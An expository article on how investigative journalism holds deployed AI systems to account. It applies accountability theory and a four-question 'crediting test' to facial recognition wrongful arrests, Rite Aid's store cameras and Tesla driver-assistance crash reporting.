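# Investigative journalism as a check on deployed AI systems

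## How a news report can lead to consequences for an AI system

Investigative journalism about artificial intelligence (AI) deals mostly with deployed systems, meaning those already in use on real people rather than in development or laboratory testing. Examples include software that helps steer cars, matches faces for the police, removes posts from social networks or answers questions in a chat window. News organisations have exposed harms that such systems caused, and in some cases the company behind the system later changed it or a public authority stepped in. It is usually harder to establish that the news report caused these responses than that they followed it.

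We use "AI" broadly in this section. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to any deployed product with a significant algorithmic or data-defined component. This includes chatbots and recommendation systems, but also the fairly simple formulas some courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

Most journalism about AI systems is not investigative. A story announcing a carmaker's new driver-assistance software is product news, and a column arguing that the software is dangerous is commentary. Gathering crash reports that the carmaker wants to keep private is investigative work. Richard Tofel, in *Issues Around Impact*, written when he was president of the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica, defined investigative journalism as work that seeks to reveal something a person or institution with some power wants to keep secret. Kaplan (2008), in *Investigating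 the Investigators*, a doctoral study of American newspaper reporters, used a definition that also requires original, time-consuming digging by the reporter. That requirement matters when deciding whether a newspaper can take credit for a case, because many stories that read like exposés cover an inquiry that a prosecutor or agency had already begun.

### What accountability requires

The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is much narrower than the word's use in political speech, where it can mean almost anything good.

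In Bovens's definition of accountability, the forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a single person. A company that publishes a safety report on its own chatbot is being transparent, but that alone does not make it accountable, because no particular person or body gets to question it. The forum does not have to punish anyone, but consequences must be possible. Bovens had European public bodies in mind, and the definition needs some adjustment to fit private companies, which owe explanations to fewer people than a ministry does.

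Bovens lists journalists among the possible forums, and a reporter can question a company and judge it in print. The company's obligation to answer is weak, however, because it can decline to comment and the reporter has no power to make it respond or hand over its files. Reporters can use freedom of information laws to request government records, but these laws generally don't cover private companies. Bovens counts bad publicity as a consequence in itself, and it may not be a small one for a company that depends on its users' trust. But a reporter cannot fine a company, recall a car or order a police force to stop using a product, so any firmer consequence has to come from someone else.

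Ombudsmen are in much the same position. Bovens notes that they can expose mismanagement and recommend a remedy but usually cannot enforce it, so they leave enforcement to a parliament that can put pressure on a minister. Schillemans and Jacobs (2016), in *The media and public accountability*, call the equivalent role of the press its trigger function. In their example, a mayor complained that the Dutch agency that houses asylum seekers had lost control of temporary housing. After the press covered the complaint, members of parliament asked questions that the agency had to answer. Schillemans and Jacobs also describe the press as a forum for criticism, an amplifier that reports on formal proceedings, and a "spark" that leads an organisation to examine its own conduct because it fears future coverage.

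### Routes from publication to consequence

For a deployed AI system, a published finding can lead to consequences by five main routes.

- The company changes the product. This is often the quickest route, because the company needs nobody's permission, and for the same reason the company can quietly undo the change later.
- A regulator opens a case. Many regulators can demand internal documents, so a case may establish far more than the original story did, though often years afterwards.
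- Legislators hold a hearing or pass a law.
- Victims sue. A court can award compensation, and litigation can also force documents into the open.
- A customer cancels a contract. This applies where a police force, a welfare office or an employer bought the system from a vendor, who may go on selling it to others.

The ways a news report can lead to consequences depend partly on who is responsible for the harm, which can be unclear with AI systems. For example, one firm builds the software, an agency buys it, and an official acts on its output. Bovens uses the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty outsiders have in working out who contributed what to a bad result. If a reporter proves that a harm occurred but not whose decision caused it, each party can blame the others.

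Birhane and colleagues examined AI audits, meaning independent checks of how AI systems behave, by universities, law firms, consultancies, governments, campaign groups and news organisations. They judged the journalists' audits the most consequential. The results they list include a settlement in which the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using a particular audience tool for housing advertisements, and they write that the reporting "directly inspired" official action of this kind. However, they included only two news outlets, ProPublica and The Markup, which they chose for their prominence, so their ranking doesn't show how often an ordinary investigation leads to consequences.

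Campaign groups also use these routes. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against welfare cuts that an algorithm had set for people with developmental disabilities. After another campaign group filed a formal complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission, HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, announced that it would stop analysing their faces. Birhane and colleagues list both as results of work outside journalism. When a newspaper, a campaign group and a law firm all pursue the same company, each can plausibly claim that its own work made the difference.

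Companies can also challenge a report legally. Kaplan describes research on two American television exposés whose targets did this, one about the supermarket chain Food Lion and the other about General Motors trucks. Other news organisations then wrote mostly about the broadcasters' ethics and much less about the hazards the programmes had raised.

### Who has to be persuaded

In the popular view, an investigative story outrages the public, and the public then forces officials to act. Protess, Cook and colleagues (1991) named this the Mobilization Model in *Journalism of Outrage* and tested it on six American investigations. Reporters told the researchers about stories in advance so that they could survey the public before and after each one ran. The researchers also followed each investigation from the newsroom to any policy that resulted.

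The model did badly because public opinion and policy did not consistently move together. Some policies changed without a shift in opinion, and some public outcries led to no policy change. In most of the six cases, according to Kaplan's account of the book, officials announced reform proposals before the full investigation was published. They could do this because reporters had been talking to them during the investigation. Protess and colleagues called this arrangement "coalition journalism" and concluded that this contact affected the policy agenda more than publication did. Officials had reason to cooperate, since an exposé gave them a chance to appear as part of the solution instead of part of the problem.

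Reform still sped up in all six cases after the stories ran, and in five of them the problem became a priority for policymakers. But reform also depended on officials accepting that the problem was real, on a workable remedy being available and on a favourable political climate, none of which reporters control.

Tofel came to a similar view from inside a newsroom. In 2010 ProPublica and the broadcaster NPR reported that the Pentagon was failing to recognise brain injuries among American troops. NPR's programmes reached many millions of listeners a day, yet by Tofel's account the Pentagon acted only when the stories began to appear in *Stars and Stripes*, a newspaper for the military with about 300,000 daily readers, including senior officers. His account fits what Protess and colleagues found, but his inference deserves some suspicion. The earlier broadcasts may have had a delayed effect,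 and there is no way to know whether the Pentagon would have acted without them.

Kaplan surveyed and interviewed investigative journalists nearly two decades after the Protess study and found that they contacted policymakers about their stories more often than their predecessors had. But they still strongly believed that the public played a crucial part in changing policy.

Public anger over a news report could plausibly influence AI companies more than it influenced the officials in the 1991 study by Protess and colleagues, though the study did not test this. It covered six investigations, all from before the web, and focused on their effects on public policy. A technology company can lose users and advertisers, and it can change a product without waiting for a legislature.

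### A practice gets a name

Reporters had examined computer systems for years before anyone treated the work as a distinct kind of journalism. The usual starting point is *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting* (2013) by Nicholas Diakopoulos, then a fellow at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The paper, which he presented in draft in New York that December, argued that algorithms had become "the new power brokers in society" and that journalists could act as a check on them while regulation slowly took shape.

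The practical obstacle was secrecy, since companies treat their code as a trade secret and even a government agency may refuse to release software it bought from a contractor. Diakopoulos's answer was reverse engineering, which means working out how a system behaves from its inputs and outputs. A reporter who can control the inputs varies them and records the results. The *Wall Street Journal* did this with online shops by simulating customers in different places, and found that distance from a rival's store explained about 90 percent of the price pattern at the office-supply chain Staples. A reporter who can see only the outputs has to guess at the rest.

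Journalists can guess wrong about how a system works, as one of the paper's five case studies shows. ProPublica collected thousands of emails from Barack Obama's 2012 presidential campaign, along with survey answers from recipients, to work out how the campaign tailored its messages. It reported that one set of messages targeted people by age. After the election, its journalists learned that the campaign had used donation history, which happened to correlate with age. They were right that different people got different messages but wrong about the reason, which would matter a great deal to a regulator or a court.

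In 2013 Chase Davis, an editor at *The New York Times*, told Diakopoulos that a regular beat on algorithms "would be a stretch" because the subject had no single unifying theme. Diakopoulos later wrote in *The Algorithms Beat* that such a beat was taking shape, and pointed to ProPublica's "Machine Bias" series, which began in May 2016. In November 2025 the Global Investigative Journalism Network brought 100 journalists and technical experts from nearly 50 countries and territories to Kuala Lumpur to discuss technology reporting, and they identified AI accountability as one of the priorities.

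### The crediting test

Newsrooms like to list the reforms that followed their stories, and companies like to say that they had planned the change all along. Four questions, together called the crediting test, help to judge between them:

1. Did the authority that acted already know about the harm?
2. Does the timing fit?
3. Do official documents cite the report?
4. Did the change last?

The authority that acts on a news report can be a regulator, a court, a customer or the company's own management. If it knew nothing before the story, the case for crediting the reporter is strong. If it knew and had done nothing, the story may still have prompted it to act. If it was already investigating, the story at most sped up the investigation, which is a real but smaller effect.

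A news report cannot have caused something that happened before anyone had heard of the story. But its influence can begin before publication, when the reporter first calls the company or agency. In the Protess study, officials announced reforms before the story was published, and counting only from the publication date would treat them as having acted on their own.

Dates alone are weak evidence that a news report caused a company to change its system, as an example from Diakopoulos shows. Around 2013, dozens of websites were republishing police photographs of people under arrest, and some charged a fee to take a picture down. Google's search ranking made this worse by placing the photographs high among the results for a person's name. *The New York Times* published an article about the sites on 5 October 2013. Two days later, a trade publication, Search Engine Land, reported that Google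 had changed its ranking algorithm to push them down. The article came first, but Google seems unlikely to have designed and released the change over a weekend. Either the newspaper's questions reached the company well before the article came out, or Google was already working on the problem for its own reasons.

When a regulator's complaint, a court filing or a legislative report cites a news story, the citation shows that the story at least reached the people who acted. The lack of a citation is weaker evidence that it didn't, because lawyers generally prefer evidence they gathered themselves, even if a news story led them to it.

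Whether a change lasted matters more for judging how large a report's effect was than for judging whether the report caused it. Protess and colleagues distinguished official discussion, such as hearings, from penalties against particular people or organisations and from changes to rules or laws. Holding a hearing requires very little of a legislator, and promising a fix can require just as little of a company. The way to find out whether the company did more than promise is a retest, in which someone repeats the original test after the promised fix.

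Even four favourable answers are not proof, because they cannot show what would have happened without the story. The test also misses influence that leaves no record. If a company repairs a system because it fears the next investigation, which is the "spark" that Schillemans and Jacobs describe, there may be no article to compare with the date of the repair and no document to cite.

The consequences also depend heavily on the reporter's evidence. Investigations of AI systems have relied on individual cases, official records, leaked documents, reporters' own tests and statistical analysis of large numbers of decisions. One wrongful arrest after a bad facial recognition match, if the records confirm it, shows that the system can fail and that the police acted on the failure. To say how often that happens, a reporter would also need the total number of searches the police ran, which police forces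 rarely publish.

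## Individual arrests, store visits and police records as evidence on facial recognition

Most of what the public knows about wrongful arrests involving facial recognition comes from reporters and defence lawyers who documented cases one at a time, some of them very thoroughly. Judging these cases requires some understanding of what the software does, because police have repeatedly misread its results.

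### How a police search works

A search begins with a probe image, usually a still from a security camera. The software finds the face, converts it into a list of numbers and compares that list with those for every photograph in a gallery. The NYPD uses a gallery of arrest and parole photographs, according to its official policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026). Some other forces also search driving licence photographs.

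The software gives each comparison a similarity score and returns a ranked list of candidates. An analyst then picks one candidate or none. In New York, a second analyst must look at the match and a supervisor must approve it before detectives receive it. The detectives must then find other evidence before they arrest anyone.

The software can produce a list of candidates even if the person in the probe image is not in the gallery. Some systems return only candidates who score above a threshold, while others return a fixed number of the closest faces, even if the resemblance is poor. Both kinds of list may contain false matches, which pair the probe image with the wrong person.

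Suppose a gallery holds photographs of one million people, and the system wrongly accepts one in every 100,000 comparisons between different people. A search will then return ten innocent people on average. If the culprit is also in the gallery and the software finds them, the list has eleven names, and a name picked at random has about a 9 percent chance of being right. If there is only an even chance that the culprit is in the gallery, that figure drops to about 4.5 percent.

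Analysts don't pick candidates at random, and with a sharp photograph the top candidate is much more likely to be right than the tenth. The best current algorithms can also achieve false match rates far below one in 100,000. At one in ten million, the same gallery would produce a false candidate in only about one search in ten. But police often have only a dark or blurred probe image, which removes much of this advantage.

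A police report may describe a result as an "85 percent match". The number only measures how alike two faces are, on a scale the vendor chose, though it can sound like an 85 percent chance that the suspect is guilty. It doesn't account for the size of the photo gallery or the chance that the culprit is missing from it, and several people in one search could each score 85. Even a correct identification would not prove guilt, since the camera may have recorded a bystander.

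Asking a witness to confirm a match is a weaker check than it seems, because the software selected the candidate for resembling the person in the video. A witness who sees that candidate in a photo line-up has good reason to pick them, even if the candidate is innocent.

### Clearview and its customers

Police forces mostly searched government photographs until Clearview AI, a New York start-up, offered them a much larger collection. Kashmir Hill's *New York Times* article *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It* revealed in January 2020 that Clearview had copied more than three billion photographs from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and other websites. The company told Hill that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its app in the previous year.

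Hill worked from public records, interviews with police officers and investors, and the app's code, which the newspaper analysed. She also asked several officers to run her photograph through the app. Company representatives soon phoned those officers to ask if they were talking to the media, so Clearview could evidently see whom the police were searching for.

No independent body had tested how often the app produced false matches. At the one in 100,000 rate used above, a search of three billion photographs would yield 30,000 false candidates. Clearview's real rate was surely different, and many of its photographs show the same people, but a larger gallery needs a much more accurate algorithm to be as safe as a smaller one.

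Six days after the article appeared, New Jersey's attorney general, Gurbir Grewal, told prosecutors in the state that police should stop using Clearview's app, and told the *Times* that he had not heard of the company before that week. Canadian privacy commissioners opened an investigation in February 2020, citing media reports, and found a year later that Clearview had broken Canadian law. These responses are strong evidence under the crediting test because the officials hadn't known about Clearview's practices, acted within weeks and named the coverage as the cause.

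The effect on Clearview's main business was smaller. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the company in Illinois four months after the story, and under a 2022 settlement Clearview agreed not to sell access to its gallery to most private businesses in the United States. The company was still allowed to sell to police forces in most of the country and continued to do so.

New York police officials had denied any relationship with Clearview, "formally or informally". BuzzFeed News then found that the department had run about 11,000 searches on Clearview's app, and *MIT Technology Review* later examined emails between the department and the company from October 2018 to February 2020, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD not true blue when it comes to facial recognition transparency*.

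Two weeks after the 11,000 searches became public, the department issued a written facial recognition policy. In a statement quoted in Biometric Update's *NYPD's new facial recognition policy sparks immediate calls for a ban*, the campaign group Surveillance Technology Oversight Project pointed out the timing and complained that the policy only wrote down what the police were already doing. But the department had already said, in a statement printed in FOX 5 NY's *NYPD defends how it uses facial-recognition tech*, that it was reviewing its facial recognition procedures. The leak may have sped up the policy, but it probably wasn't the reason the department wrote one.

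### The arrest of Robert Williams

In June 2020 Hill published *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*, about what the *Times* thought might be the first known case of an American arrested because of a false match. In October 2018 a thief took five watches worth $3,800 from a Detroit shop. The Michigan State Police searched a grainy still from the shop's camera against a gallery that included an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man from a Detroit suburb.

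Detroit police put that photograph in a line-up and showed the line-up to a security contractor, who picked Williams. The contractor had not witnessed the theft, only watched the same video. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. During questioning he held the still next to his face, and the detectives could see that they had the wrong man.

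Hill's account is valuable mainly because it follows the error through each stage. The state police had warned Detroit police, in bold capital letters, that the result was only an investigative lead and not grounds for arrest. Officers made the arrest anyway, relying on a line-up that added almost no new information.

The county prosecutor apologised soon after the story ran and offered to help clear Williams's record. Williams sued in 2021, represented by the ACLU and a University of Michigan law clinic. In June 2024, four years after the story, Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules. Its police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a facial recognition result or on a line-up that directly follows one. The city also agreed to review cases since 2017 in which officers had used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for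 four years.

The *Times* is hard to credit with much of this settlement. Detroit knew about the arrest before Hill did, and its police oversight board had already restricted searches to violent crimes and home invasions in September 2019. The ACLU was working on the case before the story came out and filed a complaint with the city the day it was published. The story made the arrest famous, which may have helped Williams negotiate, but he could have sued without it.

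Publicity also did not prevent another wrongful arrest. In February 2023, almost three years after the story, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after another false match. Detroit police ran nine facial recognition searches in 2025, 91 percent fewer than in 2023, according to figures from the local newsroom BridgeDetroit cited in Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. That implies about 100 searches in 2023, so the city's three known misidentifications look less like rare accidents than they would among tens of thousands of searches. The decline followed three lawsuits, a new round of police rules and the settlement, and no one can say how much each contributed.

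### Cameras in Rite Aid stores

A shop can use facial recognition without making an arrest or leaving a court record, so reporters need another way to find it. In July 2020 Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported that the American drugstore chain Rite Aid had installed facial recognition in about 200 stores over eight years. The system compared shoppers' faces with a gallery of people the company suspected of past theft or other misconduct, and alerted staff when it found a match.

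Reuters established this through interviews, company documents and store visits. Between October 2019 and July 2020, its reporters went to 75 Rite Aid stores in Manhattan and central Los Angeles and found the cameras in 33 of them. They could recognise them by sight because most carried a model name or a serial number with the vendor's initials. In a few stores, security staff showed the reporters how the system worked.

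Unlike a single arrest, the visits also gave Reuters a denominator. The cameras were in 17 of 25 stores in poorer areas and 10 of 40 in wealthier ones. (The reporters couldn't clearly classify the areas around the remaining ten.) These counts are good evidence of where Rite Aid put its cameras in two cities, but they don't measure how often the system was wrong. For that, Reuters had to rely on shoppers and former staff. One Los Angeles customer, for example, said that a manager had ordered him out of a store because of a photograph of someone else.

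After the reporters sent Rite Aid their findings, the company told Reuters that it had stopped using the software. It attributed the decision partly to a wider rethink in the technology industry, where IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had all limited sales of facial recognition to American police the previous month. Still, Rite Aid had used the system for eight years and announced its end within days of hearing from Reuters, so the reporters' questions very likely determined at least the timing.

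In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security purposes for five years. The commission had obtained internal company records and alleged far more than Reuters had been able to report. According to its complaint, the system had wrongly flagged customers thousands of times, and staff had followed people around stores, searched them or called the police. Over five days, the system generated more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores for a single photograph in its database. One person could not have visited all those stores, so most of the alerts had to be false.

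The timing here is also consistent with the reporting having led to the investigation, which Rite Aid said began after it had switched the cameras off. But the commission already had a reason to watch Rite Aid, which had been under a data security order since 2010, and the commission based its case on the company's records rather than the news story. Reuters probably prompted the investigation, and the commission established most of the harm. The ban soon had little practical effect because Rite Aid went bankrupt and closed its last stores in October 2025.

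### Only a lead

Police forces answer most of these stories by arguing that a match is only a lead. New York's department says on its website that a match "does not establish probable cause to arrest", according to Good Morning America. In the Amsterdam News article *Probe NYPD misuse of facial recognition, Legal Aid urges inspector general* (2025), a department spokesperson said that officers will never make an arrest using the technology alone. Vendors, including Clearview, also tell customers to check results against other evidence.

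This reply has some merit. If the Detroit detective had checked where Williams was on the day of the theft, he might have been cleared without an arrest. Facial recognition leads are also sometimes useful. New York's police credit the technology with helping to solve homicides, rapes and robberies, and with identifying a woman with Alzheimer's disease who was in hospital.

In January 2025 *The Washington Post* published the best evidence so far on whether officers treat a facial recognition match as only a lead. For *Arrested by AI*, Douglas MacMillan, David Ovalle and Aaron Schaffer reviewed police reports, court files and other documents from 23 police departments that kept detailed records of their facial recognition use. They found that 15 of them, in 12 states, had arrested people whom the software had identified without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. In most of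 those cases the officers broke their own department's rules. One police report described an unconfirmed result as a "100% match".

The *Post* also examined eight known wrongful arrests, two of them previously unreported. Police had skipped basic steps such as checking an alibi or comparing fingerprints. Police in the St. Louis area arrested Christopher Gatlin over an assault on a security guard, and he spent more than a year in jail before prosecutors dropped the case.

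The review seriously weakens the claim that the rule protects people, but 15 out of 23 is not a national rate, because the *Post* could only study departments with usable records, which may be better or worse than the others. An arrest made without independent evidence can also turn out to be correct. The review has had few visible consequences of its own. Within days, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, cited it as another reason to ban police use of the technology (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*), but the group had been calling for a ban for years.

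### Jacksonville

Cases from the Jacksonville area of Florida, which came to wide attention in 2026, closely resemble those in the *Post*'s review. Police in Jacksonville Beach accused Robert Dillon of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's. He told them he had been more than 300 miles away at the time, but they had a facial recognition match and did not believe him, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. Action News Jax, a local broadcaster, had reported in 2025 that the software rated Dillon a 93 percent match. The authorities later cleared him.

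The software matched Dillon in 2023, and police arrested him eight months later, according to Waagmeester (2026) in *Florida law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect*. The police therefore had plenty of time to check his alibi. The ACLU sued on his behalf in June 2026. The suit names both the Jacksonville Beach police and the Jacksonville sheriff's office, according to Minor (2026) in *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO after AI facial recognition*. A court may therefore have to decide which agency was responsible for which mistake.

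In *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, Kate Payne (September 2026) reported on another innocent man, a 38-year-old father she calls "Nick". The sheriff's office arrested him after a facial recognition search. Payne put the cost to him at $45,000, and a court separated him from his daughter for a time. A judge had ordered officials to erase the records of the case, but a police report survived.

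That surviving report points to one reason such arrests are hard to count. When the system works as intended after a wrongful arrest, officials destroy the records, so reporters can no longer find them. Victims also have good reasons to keep quiet about an accusation they have just escaped.

Two days after Payne's story, McConvey (2026) wrote in the trade press article *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* that officers had treated candidates from the software as probable cause when they should have investigated them independently. It is too early to apply most of the crediting test. Payne's story can't have caused the Dillon lawsuit, which came more than three months earlier, but it may affect how the sheriff's office responds to the suit.

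### A watchdog examines the New York police

On 17 November 2026 the inspector general for the New York police, part of the city's Department of Investigation, published a report on the police department's facial recognition policy. The inspector general found that the police largely complied with the city's surveillance transparency law but had weaknesses in training, oversight and record keeping, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*.

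The police ran about 26,000 facial recognition searches in 2025, and roughly a third of one division's searches went ahead without the required supervisor's review. CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, took these figures from other news outlets and published them in two articles. The figures warrant some caution because the articles disagree about who ran the searches. *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) attributes all 26,000 to the Intelligence Division, while *Biometrics* (2026) attributes them to a different unit. If *Biometrics* is right, the number of unreviewed searches could be well below the 8,700 in CaraComp's headline.

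Investigators also found that officers had used photographs of well-known people as stand-ins for suspects, against department policy. Clare Garvie, a researcher at Georgetown University's law school, had exposed this practice in 2019. In Garvie's best-known example, detectives thought a man suspected of stealing beer looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with a photograph of Harrelson.

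Two arrests helped draw the watchdog's attention. Police arrested Trevis Williams (no relation to Robert) in April 2025 over a public lewdness incident in Manhattan and held him for two days. The suspect was about 5 feet 6 inches tall, and Williams is 6 feet 2. *The New York Times* reported the case that August.

The local news site The City reported the other arrest, of a student named Zuhdi Ahmed. Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics* explains that investigators identified Ahmed from photographs of a school play, a formal dance and a graduation, which police may not search under their own rules. A fire marshal used Clearview on a detective's behalf. The case therefore shows officers getting around a restriction, which is a different problem from a false match. A judge dismissed the case two months after the arrest.

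In August 2025 the Legal Aid Society (2025), which represents defendants who can't afford a lawyer, asked the inspector general to investigate. The Society said in its press release that the request followed the news reports on both cases, and its letter cited The City's story and a court ruling. The inspector general then included the letter in the November 2026 report, which makes the path from a news story to an official document unusually easy to trace.

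Even so, the reporting doesn't deserve all the credit. The inspector general already had a legal duty to audit the department's surveillance tools every year, and had criticised the facial recognition policy in 2022 for giving minimal information about how police used the technology, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance biometrics it deploys*. Legal Aid was also directly involved, since one of its lawyers, Diane Akerman, had defended Trevis Williams. Reporters and lawyers were working on the same cases, much as reporters and officials did in the investigations that Protess and colleagues followed. The press probably influenced what the inspector general examined in this audit, but an audit would have happened anyway.

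The police said they were reviewing the report, and no one yet knows if it will change anything. Their record suggests partial compliance at best, because by April 2025 they had fully implemented only about half of the inspector general's recommendations from the previous decade, according to *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (New York City Department of Investigation, 2025).

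### Counting wrongful arrests

In April 2024 the ACLU knew of at least seven wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a false facial recognition match, and nearly all the victims were Black. The *Post* had identified eight by January 2025, and by June 2026 CBS News put the total at over a dozen. The count may have risen because there were more errors, more searches or more reporters looking for cases.

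The totals are certainly too low. The Chief reports that Legal Aid has seen seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in New York over the last five years. None of the *Post*'s eight cases came from New York. If one organisation in one city has seen about as many cases as a national newspaper found across the country, there are probably many more that nobody has publicised.

The New York numbers don't give a useful error rate. If the police ran 26,000 searches a year for five years, seven wrongful arrests would be about one for every 19,000 searches. That rate is misleadingly low, because Legal Aid sees only its own clients and most searches never lead to an arrest. The useful figure would be the share of arrests following a match in which police had the wrong person, but nobody has published the numbers needed to calculate it.

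Laboratory tests can't fill the gap either. The "Actionable Auditing" study, for example, measured the error rates of commercial face analysis products on a fixed set of photographs, but wrongful arrests also depend on the analysts, detectives and witnesses who handle the result. The individual cases show how those people fail. Officers in Detroit, New York and Florida arrested people based on a resemblance when basic checks could have cleared them.

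Police records could show how common this is, but obtaining them is slow. In October 2026, New York's police commissioner faced a possible contempt of court ruling in a dispute over 125,000 surveillance records. *The Fight to Release 125,000 NYPD Surveillance Records Might Land Commissioner Tisch* (Pinto, 2026) describes the years of delays and denials that came before.

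## Crash reports, video and company data as evidence on driving systems

Reporters who investigate driving systems can use a running official record of failures, which reporters covering facial recognition lack. Since 2021, companies have had to tell the US government about many crashes involving their automated driving features. The record has gaps and leaves out how many miles the cars drove, but news organisations have added to it with police files, video and data from the cars.

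### Who is driving, and what companies must report

A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers, brakes and accelerates while a person watches the road and remains responsible for the car. Tesla's Autopilot, for example, combines steering that keeps the car in its lane with cruise control that keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) also handles city streets, but despite its name it is still Level 2. Driverless cars, such as the robotaxis of Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo, need nobody at the wheel within their operating area.

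Whether a car assists a driver or drives itself affects who gets blamed for a crash. When an assisted car hits a stopped lorry, the carmaker can reply that the driver should have braked. A robotaxi company has no driver to blame, although other road users or its own remote staff may have contributed.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began requiring crash reports for both kinds of system in June 2021. Its *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) required companies to report the most serious crashes within one day of learning of them and to send an update on the tenth day, according to Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021). Crashes covered by the one-day rule included those involving a death or an injury that needed hospital treatment.

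Under NHTSA's reporting rule, a crash counts if the driving system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Without that margin, the rule would miss many crashes. Fortune (2022) reported that in 16 Tesla crashes NHTSA studied, Autopilot had given up control less than a second before impact on average. But because of the margin, a report establishes only that the system was on shortly before the crash, and the system may have had nothing to do with it. NHTSA eased some of the reporting requirements in 2025. Tesla withholds the written description of nearly every crash as confidential.

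### Counting Tesla crashes

In June 2023 *The Washington Post* used the federal data for an article headlined "17 fatalities, 736 crashes", which covered crashes since 2019 involving Teslas with driver assistance in use. Eleven of the 17 fatal crashes had happened since May 2022, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Tesla Autopilot Behind More Crashes*. A year earlier, the authorities had publicly tied only three deaths to the technology.

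A crash count can rise because more drivers are using a system, even if the system isn't getting more dangerous. Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Involved In 736 Crashes And 17 Deaths* noted that Tesla's rapid expansion of Full Self-Driving to many more drivers was a likely reason for the increase. Missy Cummings, an engineer who had advised NHTSA and often criticised Tesla, made the same point to the *Post*, but also argued that Tesla's crashes were unusually severe, according to George Mason University's *Washington Post quotes Missy Cummings on Tesla's Autopilot* (2023).

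Other journalists could not reproduce the *Post*'s totals. The *Post* had attributed 736 of 807 crashes to Tesla, or 91 percent. CarAdvice's *Tesla’s semi-autonomous driving tech killed 11 people in the US* found 754 of 916 in the public data, or 82 percent. Duplicates may explain some of the gap, since companies file updated reports on the same crash.

Either share exaggerates the difference between Tesla and its rivals, because a company that learns of more crashes has to report more. Tesla's cars can send crash data to the company automatically, while most other carmakers that NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers to tell them. Tesla still misses some crashes, because a car may have no signal or the crash may damage its antenna, and the company generally receives data only when airbags or similar devices go off.

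### Working out what happened in each crash

*The Washington Post* established how many reports there were, while *The Wall Street Journal* tried to find out what the cars had done. For a July 2024 video, *The Hidden Autopilot Data That Reveals Why Teslas Crash*, the *Journal*'s reporters collected crash reports from individual states and matched them with the reports Tesla had sent to the federal government. They could piece together 222 of more than 1,000 crashes. In 44 of the 222, a Tesla on Autopilot had veered suddenly, and in 31 it had failed to stop or yield for something in front of it. Those 31 crashes accounted for the worst injuries and deaths.

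Steven Hendrickson died when his Tesla hit an overturned lorry in California before dawn in May 2021. Tesla told the newspaper that the car had warned him 19 times to keep his hands on the wheel and had started to brake before impact. The newspaper obtained video and partial data from the crash, and experts who examined them thought the software had probably never learned to recognise an overturned trailer.

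An anonymous hacker gave the newspaper a rare set of raw data from a Tesla in a similar crash near Los Angeles. One camera had detected a crashed pickup truck on the road and another had not, and the car drove into the truck at full speed. These data come much closer to showing a cause than any federal crash report does, but they cover only one crash. The newspaper's 222 crashes aren't a random sample, because it could reconstruct only those for which it found matching state records.

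Local police files can also supply details of a crash. NPR obtained files through a records request on a crash in Washington state in which a Tesla killed a motorcyclist, Jeffrey Nissen. According to NPR's story, carried by MPR News (2025), the driver had turned on Full Self-Driving about two minutes before the collision, and the car had detected no hands on the wheel for over a minute leading up to it.

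The electric vehicle site Electrek regularly compares Tesla's reports, which still give the place, month, vehicle and time of each crash, with fatal crashes that local media covered as ordinary accidents. Its *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* listed nine confirmed cases by mid-October 2026, and Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported on three more a month later. Electrek is openly critical of Tesla's secrecy, and its cases do not all point to the same fault. In one, a Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man in another car. In another, a lorry drove into the back of a Tesla that had stopped in a motorway lane for reasons not given in the record.

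In May 2023 the German business newspaper *Handelsblatt* published the "Tesla Files", based on 100 gigabytes of material leaked from inside Tesla. Its team had spent six months examining the material, as the editor explained in a letter reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Tesla 100 GB Data Bomb Turned Over To Handelsblatt* (2023). Tesla's lawyers tried to prevent publication and blamed a "disgruntled former employee" for the leak, according to electrive's *Data leaked appears to show Tesla Autopilot malfunctions* (2023). Germany's Fraunhofer research institute checked the files for *Handelsblatt* and found no sign of forgery.

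The leak contained more than 2,400 complaints about sudden acceleration, more than 1,500 about braking, and descriptions of more than 1,000 crashes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Huge Tesla data leak reportedly reveals thousands of safety complaints* (2023). The complaints ran from 2015 to March 2022, and some came from Europe and Asia, where the American reporting order doesn't apply. Staff reportedly had instructions to give customers the results of incident reviews only verbally, according to gHacks' *Tesla leak reveals thousands of safety complaints*.

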